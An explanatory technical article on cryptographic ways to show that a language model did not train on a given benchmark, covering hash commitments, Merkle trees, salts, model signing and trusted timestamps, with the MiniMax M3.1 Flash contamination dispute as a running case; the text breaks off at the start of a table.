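# Cryptographic commitments and proofs about which data trained a model

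## What a proof about training data has to show

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, its training corpus. Developers report a model's capability as its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A score means much less if the questions were in the corpus, because the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Researchers use the term contamination when the training data includes benchmark items or close variants of them. Developers often state that they kept a benchmark out of the corpus. Tools from cryptography and computer security can back such a statement with evidence that a sceptical outsider can check. They include hash commitments, trusted timestamps, training records that others can partly re-run, signed statements from secure hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs. Each tool supports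 some part of the claim that a given model did not train on benchmark B.

Outsiders normally cannot check that claim, because most developers keep their training data secret. They have to rely on the developer's own filtering, which *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out can fail through bugs, may cover only a few benchmarks, and requires trust in the vendor. A case from October 2026 shows how such disputes can go unresolved. The Chinese developer MiniMax released a model, M3.1 Flash, that answered 56.2% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, up from 16.7% for its predecessor, M3. According to TMTPost's *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云*, a blogger known as Binkg altered a public sample question so that the right answer changed, and the model still gave the old answer. TMTPost's reporters repeated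 the trial and got the old answer in English but the right one in Chinese. Binkg suspects that MiniMax trained on the test. TMTPost notes that no request logs or training records support the accusation, and the same kind of records would be needed to refute it.

Evaluators usually respond by keeping questions private. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs AA-Omniscience, gave private test sets more weight in its September index for this reason. But an evaluator still has to send the questions to the model, which often runs on its developer's servers. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* reports that only about 600 of AA-Omniscience's roughly 6,000 questions are public, and that Artificial Analysis published its results for M3 eight days before MiniMax released the weights. MiniMax could therefore have seen the private questions, though nobody has shown that it kept them.

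Statistical tests on the finished model can provide good evidence that it was trained on particular data, but little evidence that it was not. Oren and colleagues compare the probability that a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. A model that was not trained on the benchmark should not systematically favor the published order, so a much higher probability for that order is good evidence of contamination. Finding no such difference is little evidence against contamination, because the trainer could have fed in the items separately and in random order.

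### A training run in numbers

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In each training step, the trainer's software takes a small portion of the corpus, called a batch, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better. Training on a batch with many recipes, for example, makes the model slightly better at predicting recipes. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Trainers already save checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a crash.

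Suppose a trainer goes once through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 16 million tokens, which takes 937,500 steps. Suppose also that benchmark B has 1,000 items of 200 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens in all.

B would therefore make up only one token in 75 million of the corpus, and all of it would fit into an eightieth of a single batch. Ten copies would fill an eighth of a batch. If the trainer instead put each item in a different batch, B would affect about 0.1% of the training steps and make up one part in 80,000 of each affected batch.

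Every scheme has a trainer, who trained the model and makes the claim, and a verifier, who checks it. The verifier might be a regulator, a customer, B's author or the operator of a leaderboard. The trainer declares a corpus, the exact set of training data it says produced the model. Anything else that changed the weights is undeclared data.

### The three links

The claim that a model did not train on B breaks into three smaller ones:

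1. The trainer fixed the corpus at a known time.
2. The released weights came from that corpus and nothing else.
3. The corpus contains no item of B.

Without the first link, the other two may concern different corpora. Suppose the trainer did train on B but never committed to a fixed corpus. When one verifier asks to re-run part of the training, the trainer supplies the true files, including B, and the weights match. When B's author asks to search the corpus, the trainer supplies a copy with the 1,000 items deleted, and the search finds nothing, so both checks pass even though the claim is false.

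A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to find two files that give the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. A trainer can use a hash to make a commitment, a short value published now that fixes a larger piece of data. The trainer can later reveal the data or prove things about it, but cannot change it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives two requirements for a commitment. It must be binding, so that the trainer cannot later substitute different data, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the data until the trainer does. A plain hash is binding but not always hiding. If someone publishes the hash of a one-word answer, anyone can hash "yes"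 and "no" and compare. Adding a long random string before hashing solves this. A 64-character hash is enough to fix all 15 trillion tokens of a corpus, and a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, also lets the trainer reveal one document and prove it was in the corpus without revealing the rest.

The date of the commitment also matters, because a trainer who can still choose the corpus after the weights exist can look for data that appears to lead to them. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud describe attackers who synthesise training examples so that a step moves the weights in whatever direction the attacker wants. A corpus fixed before anyone wrote B also cannot contain B, except where B borrows from older text. In the MiniMax case, a commitment to M3.1 Flash's full corpus, made before Artificial Analysis tested M3, would have ruled out the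 route Binkg suspects, provided the second link also held.

A commitment to a clean corpus does not prove that the model was trained only on that corpus. Suppose the trainer commits to a clean corpus in January and makes it public. It could then replace an eightieth of the batch with the test, B, in one of the 940,000 training steps, or run a few extra steps on B the evening before release. The commitment would be genuine and the committed corpus clean, but the model would have trained on the test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) makes the general point that showing a dataset lacks problematic material is insufficient, because the developer may have trained on a different one.

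Careful record-keeping alone does not close this gap. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that lists the documents used in each step together with a commitment to the resulting weights, and chains the entries by hashes so that any later edit can be detected. Its checks establish that the record is intact but not that the training happened as recorded, so an entry that was false when the trainer wrote it would still pass.

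Choi and colleagues gave the second link a formal definition and the name proof-of-training-data: any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Let D* be the data the trainer really used and W* the final weights. The trainer hands over a dataset, the training settings and a witness, usually the series of checkpoints, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol has to satisfy two conditions, each with a small allowed error:

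- if the trainer reports D* honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁;
- if the trainer reports some other D, by any computationally feasible trick, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

A proof about training data has to meet two conditions, which cryptographers call completeness (honest trainers pass) and soundness (cheats fail). It is hard to meet both in training because small hardware differences mean even an honest re-run never reproduces the weights exactly. A verifier who requires an exact match will reject honest trainers, while one who allows a wide margin could miss a cheat whose changes fall within it.

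The words "and nothing else" matter most for a claim about benchmarks. Choi and colleagues distinguish data subtraction, where the trainer secretly skips some of the declared data, from data addition, where it secretly trains on more. Skipping a tenth of the corpus makes the declaration false, but only addition can put B into the model, and small additions are the hardest to detect. Choi and colleagues concede that any check using much less compute than full retraining will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few points, so they aim to detect differences in a substantial fraction of the data. B is only one token in 75 million, so a protocol can be good at catching a trainer who misreports a large part of the corpus and still be close to useless for telling a leaderboard's operators whether the model trained on B.

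In more recent work, *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) aim at the stricter target of convincing a verifier that a run contained no undeclared updates, and they record every step as it happens. They prove that an honest trainer always passes, and they bound the chance that a run with at least k invalid steps passes. The bound depends on k, so the guarantee against a trainer who cheats in a thousand steps differs from the guarantee against one who cheats in a single step.

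The second link also has to reach the released weights. Balan and colleagues observe that people who use a model through an opaque online interface cannot tell which version is answering them. Even a flawless proof about one set of weights is no use if the benchmark score came from another. The trainer can commit to the weights too, and then prove that the answers came from the committed model.

Suppose the first two links hold because the trainer committed in advance and proved every step, but the corpus includes a forum thread in which somebody pasted forty of B's questions. The proof is valid even though the model is contaminated, because the third link, showing that B is absent from the corpus, is missing. Absence is harder to show than presence. The trainer can show that a document is in the corpus by pointing to it, but showing that B is absent requires accounting for all 15 trillion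 tokens, and an exact search will still miss a paraphrase or a translation. Reuel and colleagues list proof that a given sample was not used to train a given model among the problems for future research.

If the trainer opens the corpus, anybody can search it. Most trainers will not, for commercial or legal reasons. A zero-knowledge proof is designed for this situation. It shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the prover tells him whether he swapped them. A prover who could not see a difference would guess right twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ,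 but he still does not know which ball is red. For a corpus, the statement would be something like "no passage in the data behind this commitment matches an item of B", and the verifier would accept it without reading any of the documents.

All three links have to refer to the same objects. Balan and colleagues require this throughout a model's life cycle, so each stage's input must provably be the previous stage's output. In 2025, they knew of no system that had achieved this from end to end.

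### Three kinds of trainer

How strong each link must be depends on whom the verifier is worried about.

A careless trainer does not mean to cheat. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, a filter misses some, and the developer says in good faith that the corpus is clean. Oren and colleagues call this benign contamination and think it accounts for most existing cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that, according to OpenAI, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce from memory some of the original fixes in the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Accidental contamination would be enough to explain this, since the test draws on public software projects. The third link provides nearly all the protection against carelessness, and it requires a thorough search by someone outside the team that built the filter. An ordinary log is enough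 for the second link, as long as it covers the late rounds of fine-tuning as well as the main run. The first link mainly ensures that people search the right files.

The second trainer is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, introduced this kind of adversary into cryptography because the two standard models fitted real institutions badly. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious party may do anything. Companies and governments often fall in between, since they might cheat but cannot risk the embarrassment of exposure. The paper defines a deterrence factor ε, meaning that any attempt to cheat is detected with probability at least ε. Cheating can still succeed, so whether it is worth the risk depends on how much exposure would harm the cheater.

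Against a covert trainer, the first link has to be made public before the verifier chooses what to inspect, or the trainer will alter whatever the verifier picks. The second link needs a real chance of detection, which is hard to get. In the running example, if the verifier re-runs one step in a hundred, chosen at random, and the trainer put all of B into one step, the chance of detection ε is at best 0.01. That might deter a developer with a reputation to lose, but probably not a small firm that needs one good launch. The third link cannot depend on the trainer's own search.

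The third trainer will cheat at any feasible cost, even if the deception costs more than an honest run, and can tune the deception against every published check. It still cannot break a sound hash function, so the commitment holds, but the statistical evidence is no longer reliable. Oren and colleagues note that an adversary could hide an encrypted copy of a benchmark inside the weights, and that detecting it would be nearly impossible even with access to the weights. Training records are no safer. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts how attackers forged records that pass partial re-running, and did so for less than honest training would have cost.

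Choi and colleagues' definition requires a protocol to withstand this third trainer, but they say they cannot prove that theirs does, because the theory of deep learning is too immature. They test it against a list of known attacks instead. Liu and Sharma give proofs against a malicious trainer who controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage. However, their fast implementation also assumes that this trainer cannot tamper with obfuscated software running on the trainer's own machines, and a trainer of the third kind would attack that software first.

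## Committing to a corpus with hashes and Merkle trees

A trainer could commit to its whole corpus by hashing it as one file, but checking a single document would then require rehashing all 60 TB (15 trillion tokens at about four bytes each). The trainer could instead publish a separate hash for every document, but for 10 billion documents that list would take up 320 GB. A Merkle tree gives one 32-byte value for the whole corpus and a proof of about a kilobyte for any document in it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal for hashing a record of training, uses trees so that a verifier can check only part of the record. A list of hashes would be enough for a verifier who rechecks everything.

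### Preparing the documents

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, and the same text can have several byte forms. Software can store the letter "é" as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two versions have unrelated hashes. The trainer therefore needs a fixed set of rules for turning each document into bytes, called a canonical form, and has to publish it with the root. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by someone else, defines all its roots over a canonical form. Without one, a genuine document can fail a check, and a dishonest trainer can blame a real mismatch on formatting. The rules also shouldn't discard anything the model learns from. If they lowercase all text before hashing, the trainer can later change the capitals without changing the root.

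A leaf, the bottom-level hash for one item, can cover more than the item's text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hashes each training example together with its source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing. Opening such a leaf shows which licence the trainer recorded, but doesn't prove that the licence is correct. If the fields are simply joined, "12" followed by "3" gives the same string as "1" followed by "23", so Liu and Sharma require an encoding in which different inputs never produce the same bytes.

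The trainer also has to choose what each leaf represents. Documents suit a publisher who wants to know about one article, while batches suit a verifier who plans to re-run a training step. The running example has 937,500 batches, so a tree of batches needs only 20 levels, but opening one leaf exposes 16 million tokens, or about 64 MB of text. Token sequences, the fixed-length stretches that the training software reads, are much smaller, but a long document can span several of them and a benchmark question can be split between two. A trainer can also nest the units by making each batch's leaf the root of a smaller tree of sequences.

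### A tree of four documents

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so suppose that hashing a document gives a two-digit number. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Four documents with hashes 12, 85, 40 and 63 then give this tree:

```
              20
           /      \
        31          61
       /  \        /  \
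     12    85    40    63
     D1    D2    D3    D4
```

The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 85 = 631, so its parent is 31. The right pair gives 561, so its parent is 61. Those two parents give 520, so the root is 20, and the trainer publishes that number.

To prove later that D3 was in the corpus, the trainer hands over D3, its position and two hashes, 63 and 31. The verifier hashes D3 to get 40, combines 40 with 63 to get 61, then combines 31 with 61 to get 20, which matches the committed root. The verifier never sees the other three documents.

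If the trainer had edited D3 so that its hash became 41, the root would have been 41 instead of 20. Swapping D3 and D4 would have given 76, so the root fixes the order of the documents as well as their content. With the toy rule, a trainer could make any document fit by solving for a neighbouring hash that gives the same root, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

Each extra level of a binary tree doubles the number of documents it can hold. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives the depth of a tree over n items, with B children per node, as log n to the base B, rounded up. For 10 billion documents and two children per node, that is 34 levels, so a membership proof contains 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about 1.1 kB. Wider trees are shallower but their proofs are longer. With 16 children per node, the depth falls to 9, but the proof must include the hashes of 15 neighbours at every level,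 for a total of 135 hashes, or 4.3 kB.

### The cost of hashing

A processor core that computes SHA-256 at 500 MB per second, a modest speed for a current server, would hash 60 TB in 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. A machine with 64 cores would finish in about half an hour if its disks could supply the text that fast. Combining the hashes up to the Merkle root would add a percent or two to the hashing time.

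At ten cents per core-hour, building the tree would cost less than four dollars. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose corpus was about as large as the one in the running example. A trainer could therefore rebuild the tree after every revision of the corpus at negligible cost. Most of the expense would come from proving what the trainer then did with the corpus.

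The choice of hash function can affect how much computation is needed later. SHA-256 is fast on ordinary processors but inefficient inside a zero-knowledge proof. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses Poseidon, a hash function suited to such proofs, for the values it commits to during training. Liu and Sharma replay steps instead of proving them in zero knowledge, and use BLAKE3, which is built for speed.

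### What the root covers

Two developers can each publish a root for "the training data" and mean different things by it, because they could build the tree at any stage of preparing the data. A developer usually starts with raw web pages, filters out the poor ones, removes duplicates, converts the text into tokens and mixes the result with other sources.

A root over the raw pages covers documents that the filter later removed, so finding benchmark B there doesn't show that the model trained on it. B's absence isn't conclusive either, because the trainer may have mixed in other sources afterwards. The most useful root for a claim about a benchmark covers the data as the training software read it.

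The trainer could publish roots for both stages, but then somebody has to check that the cleaned corpus came from the raw one. Anyone can do this by re-running the filter if the data is open, but checking is much harder if the data is secret. Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines do not make this stage fully verifiable.

Tokenised text raises a similar problem. The model trains on tokens, but B's author will find it easier to search plain text, so a trainer might want one root for each. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, has the same problem with bank records. Its protocol commits to the columns of a table to prove that training was correct, and separately to the rows to prove that the bank had authorised each record, but it doesn't ensure that the two commitments contain the same data. Sharma has to assume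 that they do, and names closing this gap as the top priority for future work.

The remaining choice is whether to commit to a set of documents or to the exact order of training. Trainers often repeat sources they consider valuable, and a root over a set of distinct documents doesn't show whether the model trained on a page once or ten times. A verifier also can't re-run a training step, because the root doesn't show which documents went into it. Choi and colleagues therefore define the training data as an ordered dataset, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes rules for monitoring large training runs, defines it as an ordered sequence of batches.

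The trainer can fix the order without building a second tree. In *OVIG*, the model's owner publishes the root of the dataset along with the batch size and the other training rules, and anyone with the data can work out the batch schedule from them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* derives each batch from a seed and the step number. Both methods assume the trainer settles the schedule in advance, so a team that changes its data mix partway through a run would need to publish a new commitment then.

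### Salts and guessing

If the trainer publishes all 10 billion leaf hashes, computed from the documents alone, a newspaper can hash each of its articles under the published rules and look for matches. A competitor can do the same with web pages to learn which websites the trainer copied, and someone with a leaked medical file can check whether it was in the corpus.

Publishing only the root prevents most of this, because testing a guess against the root requires guessing the entire corpus. But each membership proof reveals some of the hashes below the root. In the toy tree, the proof for D3 includes 63, the hash of D4, so anyone who receives the proof can test guesses about D4.

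The usual defence is to hash each document together with a random string, called a salt. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses a salt to protect its commitment to a model's weights. Every leaf in a tree needs its own salt, because opening one document reveals its salt, and a shared salt would expose all the other documents to guessing. Storing 10 billion separate 32-byte salts would take 320 GB. The trainer can avoid this by computing each salt from one secret key and the document's position. If the trainer loses the key, it can no longer prove anything about the corpus, which would benefit a trainer with something to hide.

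Salting also prevents the public from searching the corpus. B's author could hash the 1,000 questions and look them up if the leaves were unsalted, but has to ask the trainer if they are salted. If the trainer answers that no such document exists, the author can't check this from the root alone (proving absence requires additional techniques). Salts also hide duplicates, since two copies of a page get different leaves.

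Even an unsalted list can miss benchmark questions that were in the training data. If somebody pasted forty of B's questions into a forum thread, the list would contain one hash for the whole thread and none for the individual questions.

Liu and Sharma get around this by recording two kinds of hash for every batch. A secure hash, which includes secret material, fixes the whole batch. For searching, they also apply a rolling hash, which is a fast function, to every overlapping window of L tokens. Their example code sets L to 32, so it produces one value for tokens 1 to 32, another for tokens 2 to 33, and so on. A question pasted into the middle of a long page then produces the same values as it does on its own, provided it is at least 32 tokens long and the tokeniser splits it the same way.

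Their public leaderboard already uses these values. As a training run sends in its record, the site compares the hashes with a central collection of known corpora and displays the name of any matching corpus and the percentage of the text identified. In effect, outsiders are testing guesses about the training data with the trainer's agreement.

One drawback of searchable windows is their size. At eight bytes per value, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need about 120 TB of rolling hashes, twice as much as the text. The leaderboard reduces this by storing the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes gives a false match but never misses a real one.

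The more serious drawback is privacy, because overlapping windows make guessing far easier. Someone who knows 31 consecutive tokens of a document, perhaps the standard opening of a contract, can try every token in the vocabulary as the 32nd (about 100,000 in Liu and Sharma's test model), see which window's hash appears in the list, then move along by one token and repeat. Each further token takes about 100,000 guesses, which need little computation, so a stranger could recover most of the contract. A trainer with confidential data would have to restrict who can query the hashes, or leave them out and rely on proofs.

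### Signing in practice

Hashing datasets is already routine. Git LFS, a common tool for storing large files in public repositories, identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, and people who distribute open corpora often publish checksums so that users can detect a damaged download. A checksum identifies a file's content but doesn't show who published it, so someone who breaks into the server can replace both the file and its checksum.

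A digital signature adds the publisher's identity. The main standard for signing AI models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of each file in a release and its hash, with one signature over the whole list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends putting the list into canonical form before signing it. It adds that publishers can compute a root hash so that other documents can refer to the model by a single value.

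Companies have begun by signing finished models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check signatures on IBM's own models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs models automatically during upload and records each signature in a public log.

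These signatures protect users from a model that someone altered after its release, but they aren't evidence about training data. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and its announcement shows a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature confirms that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but NVIDIA could not vouch for Meta's corpus.

Extending the standard to datasets is technically simple, since a dataset is also a collection of files. The OMS format can already include datasets, and a talk at SciPy (2025) showed how to list models and datasets together. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a standards group best known for labelling the origin of photographs, includes a signed credential for training datasets. As of mid-2025, however, Maruseac and colleagues described information about a model's training data as a planned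 addition to OMS.

CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash") from claims about provenance ("this process made this model from these inputs"). Anyone can check an integrity claim by recomputing the hash, but a signed provenance claim shows a user only that a particular company made it. If the claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is to trust that company less in future. Signing "we did not train on B" makes the claim harder for a company to disown, but the verifier still has to trust the company.

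### Linking the root to a model

Several proposals put a root at the start of a longer chain of evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that, before training begins, the trainer hash together a description of the model's architecture, the root of the dataset and the root of the initial weights. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with tampering in audio datasets, has each stage of the pipeline sign its output for the next. Its training program checks the dataset's root before loading any data, and stops if the root doesn't match.

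That last check protects an honest trainer from someone who changed the labels upstream, but it doesn't stop a dishonest trainer, who controls the program and can check one dataset and then load another. A dishonest trainer can also publish several roots and later open the one whose dataset looks cleanest.

Committing to more of the training process doesn't solve this on its own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that a trainer that produces every commitment itself can invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. A root alone is therefore no evidence for the second link, that the released weights came from the corpus.

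## Timestamps that show the corpus was fixed before the benchmark

A root fixes the contents of a corpus but doesn't include a date, so the date has to come from someone other than the trainer. If a trainer posts a root in October and claims to have computed it in January, nothing in the root shows whether that is true.

A case from web security shows the risk of trusting dates that a party chooses for itself. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the companies that sign these, called certificate authorities, also choose the dates on them. From 2016, browsers rejected certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing hash function, if they were dated 1 January 2016 or later. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* examines 62 SHA-1 certificates from an authority called WoSign, all dated Sunday 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff normally issued this type during working hours, with a break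 for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread across the day and night. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had backdated them.

Six of the 62 certificates also carried timestamps from independent public logs, which were 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. WoSign admitted that it had wrongly issued those six, along with two that a researcher had obtained in July 2016. It blamed delays and a software bug for the six and insisted that the rest were genuine. Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that it would stop trusting new WoSign certificates.

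### Getting a date from somebody else

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a timestamping service designed so that even its operator would find it very hard to backdate a document. The client sends only a hash, so the service never sees the document. Suppose a trainer's root is request number 500. The service returns a signed certificate containing the number, the time, the trainer's identity, the root and some data from certificate 499. When request 501 arrives, the service includes the trainer's root in that certificate and tells the trainer who made request 501. A verifier who suspects the trainer and the service of colluding can ask client 501 for its certificate, then client 502, and so on.

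To backdate a root to January, the service would have to change certificates that other clients have held since January. Haber and Stornetta identify one remaining attack, preparing a fake chain long enough to outlast the most suspicious challenger. Publishing the chain's current hash, for example in a newspaper, prevents this because a forger would have to alter the old copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the scheme since 1995 and prints its hash in the New York Times.

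Haber and Stornetta also describe a version without a central service. The document's hash selects clients at random, and each of them signs the time. If half the clients were willing to lie and the hash selected 80 clients, a forger would have to try about 10²⁴ hashes to find one that selected only liars. A forger normally also needs a plausible document for each hash, but a trainer can produce a new root by changing one salt. There must therefore be enough signers to make the hash search alone infeasible.

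A simpler method relies on one trusted authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies an authority that receives a hash, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result to produce a token. The authority must be honest and keep its signing key safe. A false date can't be detected from the token itself, and anyone who steals the key can make tokens for any date, so a theft casts doubt on every token signed with that key. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of all its tokens, or that clients get a second token from a different authority.

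Public logs make backdating easier to notice. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes the current form of Certificate Transparency, the system whose logs exposed WoSign. A log's operator keeps all the entries in a Merkle tree and signs the tree's root as it grows. The operator can prove that a later tree contains every earlier entry in its original position, using at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries. An operator who later added a corpus root to January's entries could not give this proof to anyone who had saved the log's signed root from the end of January.

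The operator could still show one version of the log to the verifier and another to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Newer logs reduce this risk with witnesses, outside parties who check that the log has only grown and then countersign it. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses before they trust an entry. IETF's *Updates in witness ecosystem* (2024) lists one format in which the witness also signs the time. If a verifier requires signatures from five of nine witnesses, at least five would have to sign a false date for the verifier to accept it.

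Transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* points out that witnesses don't check what the entries contain. A string of random bytes would therefore get a timestamp as easily as the root of a real corpus. The certificate logs accept only certificates, so a trainer would need a more general log, such as the one Kaggle's model-signing prototype writes to.

A trainer can also put the root into a transaction on a blockchain such as Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, and adding a block takes a lot of computation. To backdate a root, a forger would have to rebuild an old block and every block after it faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. This protection doesn't depend on any single party, but it does require honest participants to control most of the network's computing power. The computers that add blocks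 also set the times on them, which can be off by an hour or two, but this hardly matters if the root was recorded weeks before the benchmark was released.

### What an earlier root proves

Suppose a public log shows that the trainer's root existed on 12 January, and the first question for benchmark B was written on 1 June. The committed corpus can't contain any question that was new in June, because nobody had written it yet. The trainer doesn't have to open the corpus, and nobody has to search 15 trillion tokens. The dates also rule out paraphrases and translations of the new questions.

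Showing that the corpus was fixed first requires a latest possible date for the corpus and an earliest possible date for the benchmark, but a timestamp normally gives only a latest possible date. Haber and Stornetta warn that a stamp is evidence only that a document has not been backdated. A benchmark stamped in June could contain questions written two years earlier.

The verifier can trust the benchmark's authors about when they started, or look for evidence in the questions. A question about the result of a July election can't have been written before the election. Haber and Stornetta make a similar point about telephone calls. If the record of each call has to include data from the previous one, each record must have been made after the previous record and before the next. The benchmark's authors could show that arithmetic problems were written no earlier than 1 June by deriving the numbers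 from a hash that a newspaper printed that day.

### Old sources and leaked drafts

Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) note in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* that researchers often build tests from text already on the web. One such test asks whether an Amazon review is positive, and the answer is the star rating on the original page. A corpus fixed before the test was created can still contain the review and its rating.

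Jacovi and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors publish the original source alongside each item and discard items whose source reveals the answer. If the sources have dates, an evaluator can also report one score for items whose source predates the commitment and another for the rest. Suppose 300 of B's 1,000 questions come from old exam papers. The January root rules out contamination only for the other 700, so the score on those 700 is the one to rely on. Somebody still has to search the corpus to check whether it contains any of the 300.

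Drafts can also leak before a benchmark is released, often when its authors test the questions on a model hosted by its developer. Jacovi and colleagues treat a question as compromised from the first time anyone sends it to such a model, unless the developer guarantees not to train on it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. The survey counted 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

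A benchmark leak can't affect a corpus that the trainer fixed before the benchmark's first draft, but it matters if the root dates from between the first draft and the release. Benchmark authors should therefore record when they began writing as well as when they published.

Benchmark authors can also test a model without showing the questions to its developer. *TRUCE*, a system from Microsoft Research India, can run the test inside protected hardware that also hides the model's weights from the benchmark's author. For a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, this added about 1% to the time per question. A purely cryptographic method took about 230 times as long as an ordinary test.

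### Many roots for one model

A trainer can also obtain several genuine timestamps and later show only one. Suppose it trains on five existing benchmarks. In January it makes five copies of the corpus, deletes a different benchmark from each, and gets a timestamp for each copy's root. When the author of the third benchmark complains, the trainer opens the third root, which has a real January date and commits to a copy without that benchmark. Each extra tree costs less than four dollars to build.

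The verifier can't tell from the token that the other four exist. Adams and colleagues' standard forbids the authority from naming the requester in a token, and the authority can't examine what it stamps. Haber and Stornetta's certificates do name the client, but a trainer could send its requests through five different companies.

A possible remedy is to register a single root per model. Before training, the developer would record its name, the model's name and the root in a public log, and verifiers would reject any other root for that model. If the developer changed the data during training, it would add an amendment to the log, and the corpus would count as fixed only from the date of the last amendment.

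A developer could still register twenty model names and release only the one with the most convenient root. Anyone could count the other nineteen in the log, but that would prove little, because developers abandon projects for ordinary reasons. Registration leaves the developer fewer roots to choose from, but showing that it registered the right one would require evidence that the weights came from the registered corpus.

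### Dating the weights

The trainer could also keep the January corpus unchanged and train the model further on other data, as developers routinely do after the main run. Rajore and colleagues call checking whether a model is older than a benchmark an effective test for the original model, but note that it doesn't account for later updates.

The remedy is to commit to the final weights as well, which gives a stronger result than the corpus root does. If a log shows that the weights existed before anyone wrote B, the model can't have trained on B's new questions, and the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the corpus or the training run. At 500 MB per second, one processor core can hash a model with 405 billion two-byte weights (810 GB) in about 27 minutes.

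The score also has to come from those weights. Anyone can check this for a downloaded model by hashing the files, but the developer has to prove it for a model on its own servers. The evaluator has to stop the model from searching the web during the test, because it could find the answers there without having trained on them.

### Commitments to hidden questions

Benchmark owners can make commitments too. The commitment in *TRUCE* is meant to stop an owner from showing an auditor good questions and then testing models on bad ones. The owner commits to each question separately, the auditor picks some at random, and the owner opens those commitments. If only 95% of the questions were good, a random sample of 100 would contain no bad ones about 0.6% of the time. The owner then has to prove that the test used the committed questions.

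Rajore and colleagues don't use the commitment to establish a date. If the benchmark's owner added a timestamp from before a model's release, it would show that the owner hadn't chosen the questions after seeing that model's answers. This would protect developers from a biased benchmark, but it wouldn't show that the model hadn't been trained on the questions. An earlier commitment means the questions had more time to leak before training ended.

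The commitment would also help in a later dispute about contamination. Once the owner opens it, everyone knows which questions to look for in the trainer's corpus. The owner couldn't frame the trainer by copying a passage from the corpus and claiming that it had been a test question all along.

### One timeline in different orders

Suppose the trainer has registered a single corpus root and the dates are as follows:

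- 12 January: the trainer logs the corpus root.
- 20 May: the trainer logs the root of the final weights.
- 1 June: B's authors write their first question.
- 1 September: the authors release B.
- 8 September: an evaluator tests the committed weights.

In this order, the model can't have trained on B's new questions, and the weight root alone proves this. The table shows what happens if some of the dates change.

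| Change | What the dates prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
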